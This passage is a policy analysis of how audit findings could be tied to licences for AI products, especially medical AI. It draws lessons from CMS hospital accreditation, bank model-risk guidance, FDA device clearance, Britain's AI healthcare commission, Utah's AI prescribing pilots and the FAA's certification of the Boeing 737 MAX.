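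The accreditor's decision often depends on how it grades a fault. A "condition-level" fault substantially limits the hospital's ability to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. A new hospital with such a fault cannot gain accreditation until it corrects the problem and undergoes a second survey. A "standard-level" fault is less serious and does not block accreditation in the same way. CMS found that accreditors sometimes chose the lower grade when their own surveyors' notes justified the higher one. CMS staff can raise the grade and turn the hospital down, so the government has kept a partial veto.

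Until March 2020 CMS also had state surveyors fully re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. In the 2019 fiscal year they re-inspected 99 hospitals and found serious faults in 48. The accreditor had missed at least one serious fault at 42 of the 48. The next year they re-inspected 40 hospitals before the pandemic stopped the programme. They found serious faults in 19 and judged that the accreditor had missed at least one in 18. CMS calculates the miss rate as a share of all hospitals re-inspected, which gives 42 per cent for 2019 and 45 per cent for 2020.

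These figures don't translate directly into an error rate for accreditors. Some faults may have appeared after the accreditor left, and state surveyors make mistakes too. A single missed fault counts against the whole survey, even if the accreditor caught three others. The 2019 sample covered only 3 per cent of accredited hospitals. Faults in the physical environment, such as fire safety problems, have also strongly affected the results. Among agencies that care for patients at home, where surveyors have no building to inspect, the rate was only 8 per cent. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of the faults at 42 hospitals arose in under two months.

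CMS has given up these re-inspections. Under its *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), which takes effect on 16 June 2027, government observers will accompany the accreditor and record the share of required federal conditions it fails to examine. An accreditor that examines 75 of 100 required conditions has a "process disparity rate" of 25 per cent. In a small pilot, the rate averaged 10 per cent across 11 hospital surveys. This cannot show that accreditors have improved since the 42 per cent result, because an accreditor can examine every condition and still misjudge what it sees.

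Hospitals and accreditors had argued that re-inspection was burdensome and that it compared a hospital at two different times. Observing an accreditor's inspection reveals things that a second inspection would not. In the pilot, observers saw some accreditors keep to a strict timetable whatever they found, use yes-or-no checklists where state surveyors would have investigated, and accept a hospital's verbal assurance without checking it. These observations are useful for training surveyors, but CMS has lost its only regular measure of how often accredited hospitals have serious faults. An AI commission should not start without such a measure.

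The rule also shows how awkward it is to share responsibility with a private accreditor. CMS points out that an accreditor is not its agent, unlike the state agencies that survey hospitals under contract. It calls withdrawing deemed status one of its few tools for keeping accreditation up to federal standards. CMS treats a pass from the accreditor as proof of compliance, but under the text it proposed in 2024, it would make the final decision, with no appeal under its usual procedures, if observers and the accreditor could not settle a disagreement.

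### Licensing the firm and examining its models

Some regulators license a firm but not its software. An American bank needs a charter, but its supervisors do not license the statistical model that helps it decide who gets a loan. They examine how the bank manages such models. The current guidance is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace guidance from 2011.

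In the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Validators examine the model's design and data, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. For a lending model, they might compare the predicted default rate with the actual rate. If the bank needs a model urgently, it can start using it before validation is complete, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank should also validate models it buys from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

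Validators can be the bank's own employees, so the review is often internal. Under the guidance, models should face "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. A bank supervisor can then concentrate on whether the bank has such experts and listens to them, which takes far fewer examiners than testing every model in every bank.

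Audit findings about a bank's models are only loosely connected to its charter. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance is unenforceable and that supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to comply. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. The bank remains responsible for its models, and any dispute is about the bank's conduct.

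The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, but covers other machine-learning models. The regulators leave banks to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems, and in April they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. Banks therefore have the least specific guidance for the most capable AI systems they might adopt.

This approach suits large, closely supervised firms, and the regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large hospital group with its own data scientists might manage its AI tools in the same way. A small company with a single X-ray tool probably could not, because it may have nobody independent to challenge its engineers. A sector commission could reasonably audit how large firms manage low-risk models and reserve full product audits for tools that could cause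 deaths.

### How many unsafe products would get through?

The choice of link matters more when audits make mistakes. In a hypothetical example, companies apply for 1,000 licences, and 100 of the products are unsafe. The audit catches 80 per cent of the unsafe products and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore fails 80 unsafe products and 45 safe ones. It passes the other 875, of which 20 (2.3 per cent) are unsafe.

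If the audit caught only 40 per cent of the unsafe products, it would pass 915 products, and 60 of them, or 6.6 per cent, would be unsafe. The result also depends on how many of the products submitted are unsafe, so a commission can't work out how safe its licensed products are from the quality of its audits alone. If 300 of the 1,000 products were unsafe, even the better audit would pass 60 unsafe products out of 725, or 8.3 per cent.

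If a pass is enough to get a licence, all 20 unsafe products that passed in the first example go on sale. If a pass is necessary but not sufficient, the authority can run its own check on the 875 products that passed. Suppose this check is as accurate as the commission's, with independent mistakes. The authority would reject 16 of the 20 unsafe products, leaving 4 among the roughly 816 it licenses. It would also reject 5 per cent of the 855 safe products that had passed, or about 43, raising wrongful refusals from 45 to about 88. That increase may be acceptable in medical diagnosis, but it is harder to justify for recruitment tools, whose mistakes are rarely fatal.

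The second check is much less useful if it relies on the same evidence as the first. Suppose the products are all X-ray tools, and the commission and the authority both use the same test images, hardly any of which come from portable machines. Of the 20 unsafe tools that passed the first audit, 15 fail only on portable machines. The authority's experts cannot find that weakness in those images, however carefully they look. They catch 4 of the other 5, so 16 unsafe tools reach the market instead of 4. If the second check simply repeated the first, it would pass the same 875 tools, including all 20 unsafe ones.

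The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly warns banks that shared data, assumptions or methods can make several models go wrong at once. The same applies to the hospital surveys. A state surveyor who returned a few weeks later gathered fresh evidence, but an observer who walks round with the accreditor sees mostly the same wards and records on the same day, and may well overlook the same things. An authority that only reads the commission's report is even less independent. To provide a real second check, it needs its own evidence, such as complaints from hospitals or new images from places the commission did not use.

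In the same example, 45 of the 125 products that fail the first audit are safe, so more than a third of the companies have good reason to appeal. If all 125 products received a second, independent audit of the same quality, it would clear about 43 of the safe ones. It would also clear 16 of the 80 unsafe ones, raising the number of unsafe products on the market from 20 to 36. An appeal panel could do better by finding out why a product failed and testing that point in depth.

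Repeated applications would raise the risk of licensing an unsafe product. An unsafe product with a one-in-five chance of passing each independent audit has almost an even chance of passing at least one of three. The law should therefore make a company show what it has changed, or what the auditors got wrong, before it can reapply.

### Conditions, expiry and software updates

A licence can carry conditions that limit a product to the uses auditors have tested, such as the X-ray tool's restriction to fixed machines. The commission could recommend the conditions, but the authority would impose them, because a breach has legal consequences. Somebody has to be able to check that each condition is being met. For example, if a radiologist must still read every image, the hospital's computer logs can show whether a radiologist opened each image, but not how carefully they looked at it.

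Conditions can also settle a disagreement between the commission and the authority. If the commission is worried about portable machines but the authority is impressed by the benefits, the authority could license the tool for portable machines at five hospitals that agree to report every missed case. The commission should state in advance what results would justify lifting the restriction. Staged authorisation builds this gradual widening into the licence from the start.

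The authority needs evidence against a product to withdraw its licence early, but when the licence expires, the company has to show that the product is still good enough. Hospital accreditation lasts up to three years, and CMS approves an accreditor's programme for up to six. For AI tools, the term could be one year for a new kind of diagnosis and three for a tool with a good record, much as Swiss banks with few risks can be audited less often.

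Expiry dates work only if the auditors keep up. CMS reported that American accreditors had a backlog of 602 hospital surveys by the end of the 2021 fiscal year, after the pandemic interrupted inspections. An AI commission could also fall behind for more ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of engineers. If the company applied on time and the commission is late, the statute should extend the licence for a limited period, unless there is evidence of danger. Otherwise hospitals could lose a good tool only because its audit was delayed.

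Software updates are harder, because a company may release several in a year and a full audit of each would be too slow. The law could sort them by their effect:

- **No change to results.** A new screen colour or a security patch that leaves every score the same would need only a notice to the commission.
- **Changed results within the licensed use.** After retraining the model or moving the threshold for a flag, the company would submit the new version for a rerun of the commission's secret test.
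- **A new use.** To cover children or portable machines, the tool would need a new audit with suitable images and an amended licence.

A rerun should report results for each group of patients separately, because a retrained X-ray tool might miss 3 collapsed lungs in 100 overall instead of 4 and yet do worse on elderly patients. The company has a reason to describe an update as trivial, so the commission could run a sample of these updates through its test and compare the scores with those of the old version. Hospitals should be able to keep using the licensed version until a major update passes.

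The American bank guidance is looser. It lets the timing of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes, and it advises further analysis when a bank puts a model to a new use. That flexibility is sensible for a bank that validates its own models all year round. An outside commission needs firmer categories, because otherwise it learns about a change only when the company chooses to report it.

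### Suspension in an emergency

Sometimes waiting for a full audit would be dangerous. Suppose an update makes the X-ray tool stop flagging collapsed lungs at several hospitals, and two patients die before anyone notices. The authority needs the power to suspend the licence that day and hear the company afterwards. The statute should include this power however it links audit findings to licences. Without it, if a pass confers the right to sell, officials will have to wait for the auditors to reverse their finding.

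The threshold for a sudden suspension should be high, because it can destroy a small company. Medicare's rules reserve the term "immediate jeopardy" for a breach that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm or death. An AI statute could use a similar test and then set short deadlines. The commission might have 14 days to report on the fault, the company might get a hearing within 21 days, and the suspension might lapse after 60 days unless the authority renewed it and gave reasons. If the commission reported that the tool was safe and the authority disagreed, a tribunal could decide within days whether the suspension should continue.

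Suspending the whole tool may also do harm, because hospitals that have reorganised their night shifts around it might have no quick way to find the most urgent images. The authority could suspend only the faulty version and have hospitals return to the previous one, or suspend only the tool's use on portable machines. Every hospital should also keep a plan for working without the tool, and the commission could check these plans during the original audit.

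AI regulators could copy a middle course from American hospital regulation. When state surveyors find a serious fault in an accredited hospital, CMS removes its deemed status and puts it under state supervision. The hospital can stay in Medicare while it corrects the fault, but CMS ends its participation if it doesn't comply in time. Similarly, an AI company with a serious but manageable fault could keep its licence while the commission supervises it directly and the company reports missed cases every week.

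Regaining a licence should be harder than keeping one. The CMS rule of 2026 adds limits on hospitals that return after Medicare has expelled them. As proposed, the state alone would oversee such a hospital for a period that CMS sets, and CMS would not recognise private accreditation during that time. The equivalent for the X-ray tool would be a test by different auditors from those who first passed it, using new images that include the kind of case it missed.

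## What has happened where medical AI is assessed before use?

American hospitals can buy software similar to the invented X-ray tool in the earlier examples. It looks for collapsed lungs and moves urgent images up the radiologist's queue. To sell it, the makers needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. American law counts most software that diagnoses disease as a device, so medicine has a long record of assessing AI products before anyone may sell them.

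The FDA does two jobs that a sector audit commission and a licensing authority would split. Its reviewers examine the evidence, and the agency then decides whether the product may go on sale. The reviewers mostly read studies instead of running their own. The company picks the images, tests its software on them and sends in the results, and the reviewers can ask for more evidence if they aren't satisfied.

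For some low- and moderate-risk devices, the company can instead pay an accredited private reviewer to examine its application. The reviewer sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision, normally within 30 days. This is fairly close to a commission that advises a licensing authority, except that the company chooses and pays the reviewer.

### Three routes to the American market

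The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. Other devices usually reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind but of low or moderate risk | Controls on devices of this kind can give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective |
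| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | This device is itself safe and effective, usually on the evidence of clinical trials |

Around 97 per cent of AI devices have come through 510(k) clearance, in which the company names an older device, called the predicate, with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. For software that reads images, the company normally does this with a test on stored images with known diagnoses, and rarely with a trial on patients.

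Two decisions from 2018 show how much the evidence can vary even within one route. In February the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, Viz.ai software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist. The company compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 stored scans and showed that it could alert the specialist sooner than usual practice did. A radiologist still read every scan. The decision created a new device category, which let companies with triage tools for other conditions, including collapsed lungs, use the quicker 510(k) route.

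In April the FDA granted another De Novo request, for IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. IDx-DR decides without a specialist whether to refer the patient, so a missed case may go unnoticed for a year. Its makers ran a trial with 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that they fixed their targets in advance. The software had to detect more than 85 per cent of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. It detected 87.2 per cent and cleared 90.7 per cent. This is a good model for an audit because everyone knew the pass mark beforehand.

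A well-known weakness of the 510(k) route is that small losses can add up, because each device needs to match only its predicate, which may itself have matched an older one. If each new X-ray tool missed one more collapsed lung in 100 than its predecessor, the number missed would rise from 4 to 9 in five generations. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that clearance was not a reliable check of safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the route, partly because it is quick and because a predicate provides years of experience with similar products. Reviewers can also demand new data when they doubt a comparison. A commission could keep the speed and avoid a gradual decline by measuring every product against a fixed standard as well as against its predecessor.

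### Updating a device under a plan agreed in advance

A company normally needs a new clearance when a change could significantly affect its device's safety or effectiveness. The company initially makes that judgement itself. It may leave a mediocre model unchanged because improving it means another application.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The company can then make the planned changes to the device without applying again. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

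The maker of the X-ray tool might plan to retrain it once a year on images from new models of scanner. The protocol would specify which hospitals supply the images, how the engineers keep test images out of the training data, what result counts as a pass, and how hospitals would return to the old version if something went wrong. To pass, the new version might have to miss no more than 4 collapsed lungs in 100 overall and do no worse than the old one on elderly patients. The company could release the retrained tool if it missed 3 in 100 and met the other conditions, but would have to keep selling the old version if it missed 6.

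Under such a plan, the FDA approves the test in advance, and the company runs it and judges the result. This saves a lot of time, but a version that ought to fail may pass by chance. If each such version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a company that trains 20 of them and tests each on a fresh sample has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the company to record failures. A commission could also run the agreed test itself, which would preserve most of the time saved.

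### The evidence behind the authorisations

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025 and has grown since. About three quarters were in radiology. Each entry is one authorisation, so a product may appear more than once if the FDA has cleared several versions of it.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries for 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, in which the company tests its software on data that hospitals had already collected. None of the 54 devices that the paper classed as high-risk had a reported prospective study, which follows patients from the start of the study. The summaries for 93 devices did not report testing at more than one site.

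To see why the number of test sites matters, Wu and colleagues trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, each with data from one of three American hospital systems. Each model did substantially worse on patients from the other two systems than on patients from its own. A company that tests at one hospital could easily miss this problem, and so could an FDA reviewer who reads only that company's study.

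A later, larger count was somewhat more encouraging. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published evidence on 521 devices. They found prospective studies for 148, of which 22 were randomised trials, and retrospective studies for another 144. They found no published clinical validation for 226 devices, or 43 per cent.

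Neither count shows what the FDA's reviewers saw, because companies can submit confidential data that never appears in a summary or a journal. But hospitals can rely only on public information. If a hospital cannot find out whether a company tested its tool on portable machines, it has no good way to decide whether to use the tool at the bedside.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of the 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 had been recalled at least once, with 182 recalls in total. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start and that a stricter test might have found them. The recalls mostly affected devices with no reported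 clinical validation.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. This may be because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, or because investors push them to launch early. A recalled product may stay on the market, since the company can often correct software with an update. A device with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may be checking it. The figures are a reason to test more thoroughly before authorisation, but they don't show how many of the 60 devices a better audit would have stopped.

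### A network of assurance laboratories

One proposed remedy is for someone other than the developer to do the testing. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, by Nigam Shah, John Halamka, Suchi Saria and colleagues (2024), proposes public-private partnerships that would test AI models on patient data the developers had not used and report how well the models worked for different groups of patients. Officials from the FDA and the government's health technology office co-wrote the paper. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of hospitals, technology companies and others, set out to organise the network.

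The main objection was that large incumbents would control it. CHAI's early members included the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft. Big hospitals have the patient data and engineers that a laboratory needs, but many also develop AI tools or invest in companies that do. A start-up might therefore have to hand its product to a competitor for testing. At a House of Representatives hearing in May 2024, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks told the FDA's head of devices that the arrangement looked like an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own oversight.

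CHAI replied in October 2024 with draft rules for certifying laboratories. The rules build on the international standard for testing laboratories and require a laboratory to disclose its conflicts of interest with developers and protect developers' intellectual property. Supporters can also argue that small companies have the most to gain, because start-ups usually lack the patient data that large hospital groups already have for testing their own products.

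That argument is reasonable, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A start-up that learns its examiner has invested in a rival still needs that examiner's approval. Having a public commission choose the laboratory would help more. CHAI's laboratories also would not decide whether a product could be sold, so a good report from one would only be a certificate.

Even an impartial laboratory could not determine how a tool will perform in a particular hospital. Alexey Youssef and colleagues (2023), again including Shah, argue that hospitals should repeatedly validate AI models on their own patients instead of relying on one external test. The two proposals fit together quite well if a laboratory screens out weak products and each hospital checks the rest. But a small hospital may have no statistician to do this and may see only a few dozen patients with collapsed lungs a year.

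### Britain's national commission

Brian Anderson, who heads CHAI, also sat on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, the public body closest in name to a sector commission for medical AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and devices in the United Kingdom, launched the commission on 26 September 2025. According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the commission's task was to review the current rules and recommend new ones. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye doctor who studies regulation, chaired it. His deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The other members included a professor of machine learning, a specialist in law and technology, and the heads of several health organisations.

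The commission was a sector commission in only part of the sense used here. It had the expertise in one field that a sector audit commission would need, but it advised on rules and did not audit products, so it never reported on whether a particular X-ray tool was safe. It was also non-statutory, meaning that no act of Parliament gave it powers, such as a right to demand a company's records. It was temporary too, and MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) of its first meeting, in October 2025, record a plan for monthly meetings until May 2026 and recommendations by the summer.

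A call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reported that 65 per cent wanted more surveillance of products after sale and 61 per cent thought the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. Respondents chose to write in, and people content with the rules have less reason to do so.

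The commission also used national polling and workshops, and heard from more than 12,000 people in all. The workshops, which the Health Foundation ran with the pollster Ipsos, brought together 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and saw human oversight as a critical condition for any use of AI.

The final report, published on 10 September 2026, made 44 recommendations. It mainly argues that the present rules suit products that stay the same, whereas AI tools change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next. The commission wanted regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use instead of relying on a single approval. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it also proposed letting the public search for safety information about a particular device,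 including adverse incidents. That would fill some of the gap that researchers found in the American records. The commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA as well, which HTN reports would include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

Some of the proposals concern products that nobody outside the company assesses. In Britain, a manufacturer can declare that its device belongs in the lowest risk class, Class I, and register it without outside assessment. The commission found that many AI products enter the market this way, which leaves regulators with little idea of their risks, and thought that some needed more scrutiny. Other products fall outside the device rules. Under MHRA guidance, software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. If it leaves a patient's allergy out of the notes, only the clinician's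 review can catch the error. A sector audit commission would face the same problem with products at the edges of its field, because it could examine only those within its legal remit.

The report divides responsibility among manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital should state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't end up responsible for everything after the sale. For the X-ray tool, a contract might require the company to report any fall in accuracy and the hospital to report any missed case. The health departments would also provide a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a product.

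Monitoring all this will take staff. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation and was a member of the commission, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the capacity and skills to do it. Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that in the company's experience, performance can change once a system is in routine use. Newton's Tree stands to gain from a monitoring requirement, but the recall figures and the collapsed-lung experiment also support this claim.

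### The government's reply

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but its commitments are firmer on some than on others. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers can manage changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how risky each kind is. The government has committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation. A timetable for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

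The guidance on changes will probably cover plans like the American ones. According to MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026), the commissioners discussed such plans in March 2026 and asked what performance data a regulator could see under one, and whether a single plan could cover a whole category of technology. They agreed on the need to consider how to build surveillance after sale into the plans. Without that surveillance, a regulator would know that a company had followed the agreed procedure but not whether patients were better off.

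The MHRA is also testing products more directly through its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies can try out AI devices under controlled conditions. MHRA's *AI tools that could detect diseases earlier selected for next phase* describes a second phase with seven products, including tools meant to detect skin cancer and to shorten bowel cancer tests from weeks to minutes. The third phase, which opened for applications on the day of the government's response, focuses on monitoring devices after hospitals start using them. The Airlock is closer to the work of an audit commission than anything the national commission did. But the MHRA runs it, so the same agency still examines products and grants permission, and it covers only a handful of products at a time, a small fraction of the market.

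Britain may also come to depend more on American decisions. The MHRA's strategy for 2030 would expand the routes by which it relies on or recognises the work of trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). That would avoid examining the same product twice. It could also let in a tool that its maker had tested only on stored images from one American hospital. Britain would then have to rely on monitoring to find faults that its own audit might have caught earlier.

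### Learner plates for medical AI

The commission compared staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A hospital would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight restrictions. If the model proved safe and effective there, the MHRA would grant a fuller authorisation. Patients could benefit from a promising tool sooner, and the regulator would get evidence from real wards, which stored images cannot provide.

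The MHRA tried something similar in an earlier pilot scheme for innovative devices, which let it give patients controlled access to a technology that met an unmet clinical need. In August 2025, the scheme's partners were still evaluating the scheme (MHRA, 2025).

The commission proposes that early deployment take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. This is sensible for safety, since a well-staffed hospital is more likely to notice a mistake, but it makes the evidence less representative. An X-ray tool that works in a large teaching hospital with a radiologist on duty all night may do harm in a small hospital without one. The last stage before full authorisation should therefore include some ordinary hospitals, still under supervision.

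The regulator would also have to be willing to refuse the full licence after a year of supervised use. By then, doctors will have come to rely on the tool, the company will have customers, and ministers may have praised it in public, so refusal will be harder than it would have been at the start. An automatic expiry date for each stage would make refusal easier.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to use staged authorisation for AI that prescribes medicines. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax particular state rules for a company under an agreement that sets conditions. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers nearly 200 common medicines, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that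 class by itself.

A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 goes further. It lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

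If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with 1 patient in 200, there is a 61 per cent chance that the first 100 patients will include no such mistake, and the AI would then move to lighter supervision with the problem undetected. The chance that there will be none among all 500 patients is only 8 per cent, so the physicians would probably see the problem before they moved to sampling. But if the mistake affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of none among 500 patients is again 61 per cent. These calculations rest on the optimistic assumption that the physicians recognise every mistake they see.

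These numbers may well be enough for creams and gels that rarely cause serious harm. They would not be enough for the X-ray tool, because a missed collapsed lung can kill and most of the first 500 patients would not have one. If 2 per cent did, the hospital would see about 10 cases, and a tool that misses 15 in 100 has a 20 per cent chance of catching all 10. A licence for such a tool should be based on the number of collapsed lungs instead of the number of patients. Supervision should loosen only when the misses stay below a stated rate, and tighten again if they rise.

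A physician paid by the company to review prescriptions has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by a client, and even an independent physician may stop reading carefully after 90 sound prescriptions in a row. A medical audit commission could appoint the reviewers itself and add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue during the first stage, to measure how many the reviewers catch before any reach a patient.

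## What do aircraft and self-driving vehicles show about audits before approval?

American aircraft manufacturers employ many of the people who check their aircraft, much as a company in Utah might pay the physicians who check prescriptions written by its AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, lets some of these employees make official findings on its behalf. This is called delegation, and it means that a regulator hands part of its checking to private bodies or to the firm it regulates.

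An airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows a factory to build copies, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one particular aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly. For the X-ray tool, the equivalents would be a licence for the software, a licence for the company, and a check on each hospital's installation.

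To get a type certificate, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and writes plans for showing that each system meets them. Its engineers produce the evidence through analysis, laboratory tests and test flights. Someone with the FAA's authority must then confirm that the system complies. A manufacturer that modifies an older aircraft can ask for an amended certificate, and the FAA concentrates on what is new. The Boeing 737 MAX received an amended certificate in March 2017 as the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Like the FDA's 510(k) clearance, an amended certificate avoids repeating old work but can preserve old compromises.

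### Boeing employees with the FAA's authority

The FAA has far fewer engineers than the industry, and the people who design an aircraft usually understand it best. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers to approve some of the work, and these engineers dealt directly with FAA staff. Under a 2005 rule, the FAA began to authorise units within companies instead, in a system called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing chose the members of its unit, who reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people worked in the unit, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them.

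The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate, and it can take back a delegated finding. Stein and colleagues counted aviation among the regimes in which public bodies take part in every audit step. That is true of aviation as a whole, but the FAA may have little involvement in approving a particular system. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans.

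### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To make it handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

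Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a system that worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA test pilots knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

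In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds, and the company did not give the FAA the simulator result. At a 2013 meeting, employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an extension of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. One of the engineers authorized to act for the FAA agreed.

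The FAA eventually left the approval of MCAS to Boeing's unit. Two MAX aircraft then crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered the software. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports. Between the crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. Although the FAA had the power to ground the fleet, it warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other regulators had already done so.

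### What the inquiries concluded

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". One of the committee's five main findings concerned "conflicted representation", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA also answered to Boeing, which was under pressure to compete with Airbus. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts.

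Democratic staff wrote the House report, and other inquiries were less critical of delegation itself. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. In 2020, a committee that advised the transportation secretary found the certification system sound, though it suggested improvements.

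The international panel's explanation seems the best of these, because it accounts for both the long safety record of delegated certification and its failure in this case. The FAA decided how closely to check MCAS based on an early description, and nobody made it reconsider when the software became more powerful. An AI commission could make the same mistake if it classed an X-ray tool as low-risk because a radiologist reads every image, then never learned that hospitals had dropped that check.

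Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". An auditor can check every stated criterion correctly and still help approve a dangerous product, so somebody has to be responsible for checking whether the criteria are adequate.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's return to certification

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA must review the assumptions behind a new or unusual safety-critical feature before it can delegate findings about it. The FAA also approves the individual members of company units, assigns them FAA advisers, and can fine companies that interfere with their work.

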